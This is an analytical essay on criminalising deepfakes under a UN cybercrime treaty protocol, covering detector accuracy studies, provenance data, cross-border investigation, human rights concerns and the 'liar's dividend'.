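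Requiring prosecutors to prove that AI was used would help guilty defendants. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a test of deepfake detectors on clips shared online, reports that its labellers could not tell a highly skilled impressionist from an AI voice. A forger could therefore claim that an impressionist made the recording, and the prosecutor might be unable to disprove it. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution. Juries don't explain their verdicts, but Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, presents the case as a sign of how hard it is to prove that something was made with AI.

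Older offences that don't depend on AI, like those in the Indian case, avoid this problem. A former candidate for New York's City Council faces a forgery charge for allegedly using AI to post fake endorsements and news articles, according to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026).

A definition based on the use of AI can also cover honest work. Suppose a broadcaster translates a speech by Lavrov accurately and uses AI to match his lips to the English words. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* counts lip-synced videos as fake and ordinary dubbed ones as real. That distinction makes sense for testing software but would be a poor basis for a prosecution.

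A better law would make it an offence to publish a realistic false recording of a real person, knowing it is false and intending others to believe it, in order to cause a harm that the law names. This would exclude the comedian and the broadcaster. It could cover the activist if "recording" included subtitles and the law named a harm that the activist intended.

### How well does software detect deepfakes?

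Detection software does much worse on clips from social media than in the laboratory. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with 99 percent accuracy on a standard collection from 2019 fell to 68.2 percent on real-world deepfakes from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. Forgers use newer methods than those in most laboratory collections, and subtitles, stickers and beauty filters can hide the traces that detectors look for.

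Commercial tools are better, but not accurate enough to convict anyone. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* compared 22 commercial models, and the best correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio clips. Open-source audio detectors were about 7 percent less accurate on languages other than English, even after retraining, and about 18 percent less accurate when there was background music, which a forger can easily add.

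Political clips are particularly difficult for detection tools. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools on 173 political videos from social media. Of these, 141 were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been 82 percent accurate. Of the videos each tool accepted, Incode classified 77 percent correctly, AI or Not 75 percent and Hive Moderation 45 percent.

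The detection tool Hive passed two-thirds of the fakes as real. Another tool, AI or Not, missed only 17 percent of them, but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 real videos. The sample is small and probably includes genuine clips that someone had already called fake, so the tool may do better on ordinary footage. Still, a court that relied on it could easily have treated a genuine recording as a forgery.

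Fakes from the newest video generators are even harder to detect. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven of these generators to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking, and mixed them with 271 real clips. They scored nine detectors by the probability that each would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The best detector scored 69.7 percent. Another, which had scored 94.3 percent on an older collection, scored 49.8 percent.

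Retraining can correct part of the failure. All nine detectors were trained on the 2019 collection. When the team retrained the strongest one on clips from a single new generator, it scored at least 93 percent on three commercial generators absent from its training data and 70 percent on a fourth. About two-thirds of the fake clips were also generated from written descriptions and don't imitate a particular person, whereas an investigator examining a fake video of Lavrov has genuine footage to compare it with.

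### How well do people detect them?

Shykula and colleagues also showed silent five-second clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 76 percent of the real clips but only 52.6 percent of the fakes. They caught only 25 percent of the clips that LTX 2.3, a free model, made by animating a still from a real video. They called genuine clips fake almost as often, so these fakes seem to have looked as real as genuine footage.

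Other viewers did better in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), where 76 percent of 780 judgements were correct. They missed 108 of 390 deepfakes and wrongly rejected 82 of 390 real videos. The fakes were probably easier to spot, and the viewers probably had more to go on than a silent five-second clip. But they were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, which suggests that a witness's certainty is a poor guide to whether a video is real.

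Many people now distrust real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voices were real. Players identified 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar game in 2021, but recognised only 64.1 percent of real voices, down from 72.7 percent. The two games used different recordings, so growing suspicion may not explain the whole drop.

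Police officers make these mistakes too. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". Forensic experts who examined the video found no evidence of manipulation.

### Why most flagged clips could be real

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if a platform ran it on everything. Suppose that 1 percent of clips are fake, and that a detector catches 95 percent of fakes while wrongly flagging 5 percent of real clips. Out of 10,000 clips:

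- 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 9,900 are real, and the detector flags 495 of them.

The detector flags 590 clips, of which 95 are fake, so roughly five out of six flagged clips are genuine.

A stricter setting doesn't solve the problem. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their own company BitMind's detector on videos from the web. When they set it to flag only 1 percent of real videos, it caught 24 percent of the fakes. On the same 10,000 clips, it would flag 24 fakes and 99 real ones, so only about a fifth of the flagged clips would be fake.

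The results are far better if somebody selects suspicious clips first. If half the clips in a police file are fake, 95 percent of the clips flagged by the 95-percent detector are fake. Software is therefore useful for deciding what an expert should examine, but its flag is a bad reason to remove a clip automatically. Scanning everything would also catch many fakes that hardly anybody watches. In Canada's 2025 election, most deepfakes reached only small audiences, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025).

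### Can provenance data supply the proof?

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records who or what made it and any later changes. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, explain the method in a report for Microsoft, which helped found the coalition. Put simply, it has four steps:

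1. The camera or AI tool writes a record of how it made the file.
2. It adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the checksum. If somebody has altered the record or the protected part of the file, the check fails.

A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but not that the content is true. For example, a camera can sign a genuine recording of an impressionist imitating someone. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, and that the standard lets some parts of a file change without causing validation to fail.

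Provenance data is also easy to lose, because a person can delete it and a platform may drop it when compressing an upload. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists made a clip with OpenAI's video tool Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the data, and only YouTube told users that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

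Platforms have improved only slightly since. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Platforms miss some posts because they don't look for every kind of mark. Pinterest, for example, recognised OpenAI's provenance data but not Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

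The testers used tools from companies that have promised to mark their output, and they didn't try to hide anything. A forger can run an open-source model at home and never attach a mark. Most older phones and cameras don't attach provenance data either, so its absence is almost useless for judging whether a clip is fake.

A hidden watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice, can survive compression and let software find the original record. Young and colleagues think combining the watermark with the record offers the most reliable results. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or the other way round. For example, an official who wanted to discredit a genuine video of a beating could use an AI tool to brighten the sky, and the tool would accurately record an AI edit. If a platform then displayed only "made with AI", viewers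 might dismiss the beating as well. Showing them which part of the picture changed would help.

### Tracing a maker abroad

Suppose an anonymous account on an American platform posts a deepfake of an Indian minister. Even if the platform gives police in Delhi the internet addresses from which the user logged in, a telephone company, perhaps in a third country, has to identify which customer had one of those addresses at the time. The match doesn't show who was using that customer's connection, so local police may have to search a computer for the files used to make the deepfake.

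Tracing a deepfake to its maker can fail at several points. Companies delete login records, some within months. A virtual private network, which routes a user's traffic through its own servers, can hide the user's real IP address, and a good one keeps no logs. An AI company may be able to identify the customer who made a clip, but not if the forger used open-source software on his own computer. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists this problem, along with the need for cooperation from companies in other jurisdictions.

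The same work proposes that AI-made content carry hidden information identifying the user, so that investigators could trace it if it were misused. This might catch careless forgers, but it would also threaten anonymous satirists in countries where mocking the president is a crime, unless an independent court controlled access to the identities.

Governments can also refuse to help. American law lets companies voluntarily give a foreign government basic account records, but it generally bars them from handing over private messages without an American warrant, except to countries with a special agreement. A judge won't issue that warrant for conduct that American law treats as protected speech, such as an insulting parody. The UN Convention against Cybercrime would provide 24-hour contact points and a way to ask another member to preserve records before a company deletes them. These tools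 would be valuable because speed is critical in such cases, but they would not oblige countries outside the convention to help.

Investigators would mostly catch amateurs who used their own accounts. A ban could still deter some fraudsters and some people who harass others with sexual images.

### What do human rights organisations object to?

Human rights organisations object mainly to the powers the convention gives police, and did so before deepfakes entered the talks. In January 2024, ARTICLE 19's *Joint Statement on the Proposed Cybercrime Treaty Ahead of the Concluding Session* urged governments to limit the text to cybercrime and to reject it if they could not fix its faults. Negotiators cut many offences from Russia's list but kept broad rules on sharing electronic evidence.

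The later complaints focus mainly on those rules. In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a group of organisations urged states not to sign or ratify the treaty, arguing that it reaches far beyond attacks on computer systems, requires broad electronic surveillance and will make it easier for governments to abuse people's rights across borders. In its *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups, says it fears that governments will use the convention to pursue human rights defenders abroad and harass technology companies' employees.

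Technology companies share some of these worries. The Jakarta Post's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups* (2025) reports that an industry group of more than 160 firms, including Meta and Infosys, warned that the convention could criminalize security researchers and let states cooperate on almost any crime they choose. The companies' interest in receiving fewer demands for data doesn't make their warning wrong.

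A protocol that added content offences would make these problems worse, because a country that joined would have to prosecute types of speech it now tolerates.

The term "extremist content" in Ilyichev's proposal is the clearest danger to lawful speech, because Russian law uses the word "extremist" so widely. Russian courts have applied it to Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation, to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and to an "international LGBT movement" that has no members or offices. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that states must define offences of "extremist activity" clearly, so that these offences don't restrict speech more than necessary. A treaty that left the definition to each member would not meet that requirement.

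A deepfake offence is easier to defend because it could cover forged recordings rather than opinions. But if falsity were the only test, a government could still use the offence against true footage.

### How strong are the convention's safeguards?

Supporters can point to several protections in the convention. Article 6 requires members to apply it consistently with their human rights obligations. Under the same article, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of rights, including freedom of expression. Article 24 requires investigative powers to be proportionate and limited in scope and duration, with review by a court or another independent body where appropriate.

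Article 40 lets a member refuse to help if the act is not a crime in its own country, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A member may also refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the other state wants to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sex.

Police also need evidence. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founder of the think tank Tech Global Institute, told the news agency AFP that even the most democratic states need some access to data they aren't getting under existing arrangements. Diya said democratic governments might call the convention a "compromise document". The Jakarta Post reported that more than a dozen organisations called its safeguards "weak" in a letter.

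The treaty's safeguards work well if a person's data is in a country with independent courts and officials who read requests sceptically. They do much less if two governments both want to silence the same critic, because the treaty lets a state refuse a request but doesn't require it to. The state that asks for evidence can also require the other to keep the request confidential, so a journalist may not learn of it in time to object. A protocol could fix part of this by forbidding cooperation in cases about satire, journalism and political criticism, and by requiring a judge to check each request about speech.

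### Whom have governments prosecuted for false information?

In several countries, governments have used laws on false information mainly against critics and reporters. Some of the harshest examples come from Russia, including two cases that didn't involve forged recordings. In July 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a local councillor, to seven years in prison under the law on false information about the army. At a council meeting he had objected to holding a children's drawing competition while children were dying in Ukraine. In February 2023 a court in Barnaul, in Siberia, sentenced the journalist Maria Ponomarenko to six years for a post about the Russian bombing of a theatre in Mariupol where civilians were sheltering. Amnesty International had investigated and concluded that Russian forces almost certainly carried out the attack.

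Tunisia's experience is particularly relevant because its law, Decree-Law 54 of 2022, is a cybercrime decree. It provides up to five years in prison for spreading false news online, and up to ten if the target is a public official. In July 2024 a court sentenced the lawyer Sonia Dahmani to a year in prison under the decree, and an appeal court later reduced the sentence to eight months. She had sarcastically questioned on television whether migrants would really want to stay in Tunisia, a remark that is hard to call either true or false.

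A Turkish law of October 2022 sets a prison term of one to three years for publicly spreading false information about security, public order or health. Two months later, police detained Sinan Aygül, a journalist in the eastern city of Bitlis. He had tweeted that police officers and soldiers had sexually abused a girl, then withdrew the claim and apologised. In February 2023 a court sentenced him to ten months. His report may have been careless, but newspapers normally handle such mistakes by publishing a correction.

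These are prominent cases, so they can't show how often courts apply such laws fairly. The governments involved needed no treaty to bring them, but a loosely worded protocol could bring foreign police into similar prosecutions.

### What happens when politicians call true recordings fake?

Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains because the public knows convincing fakes exist. For example, a politician caught on tape can falsely claim that AI made the recording.

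The best evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw text or video reports of real political scandals, then read invented responses from the politicians. In some responses, the politician falsely blamed misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by accusing opponents of making up the story. These false claims raised politicians' support among voters of different parties, compared with saying nothing. They also worked better than an apology, according to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*.

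The false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce general trust in the media, and in a further experiment fact-checking could eliminate the politicians' gains. These results are fairly reassuring, but the team ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. Anybody can now make a realistic fake in minutes, so voters may be more willing to believe that an embarrassing video is fake.

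A Sudanese case suggests that such denials can create doubt without convincing many people. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a recording was AI-generated and that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Investigators found the recording authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared public reactions to his post with reactions to an actual deepfake. People trusted Ardol's claim less than the deepfake, but were also more uncertain about his claim.

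A defendant may only need to raise doubt about the evidence against him. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court, where the prosecution has a video of him giving an unlawful order. He could say that somebody had cloned his voice. Even if the judges didn't believe him, the claim might delay the trial and force the prosecution to pay for experts.

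The experiments tested politicians' denials that had no legal force. A law that let officials denounce recordings as fake could make such denials much more powerful, because a platform might have to remove a recording before anyone could check it. That would make it harder to do the fact-checking that removed the advantage politicians gained from their denials.

India has already tried something close to this. In 2023 the government gave itself the power to set up a unit to identify false online content about government business. Platforms that kept such content risked losing their legal protection. The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the rule, and in September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck it down as unconstitutional. India's officials can still call a clip fake, as the foreign ministry did with the video of Lavrov, but platforms don't have to agree.

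An official who wants a recording removed should have to state under penalty that it is false and supply the original if one exists. An independent body should rule on the request, and the platform should keep a copy of any recording it takes down. The law should also punish officials who knowingly denounce a true recording. American copyright law offers a modest precedent. People who knowingly misrepresent material in a removal notice can be liable for damages, but they rarely have to pay because it is hard to prove what they knew.
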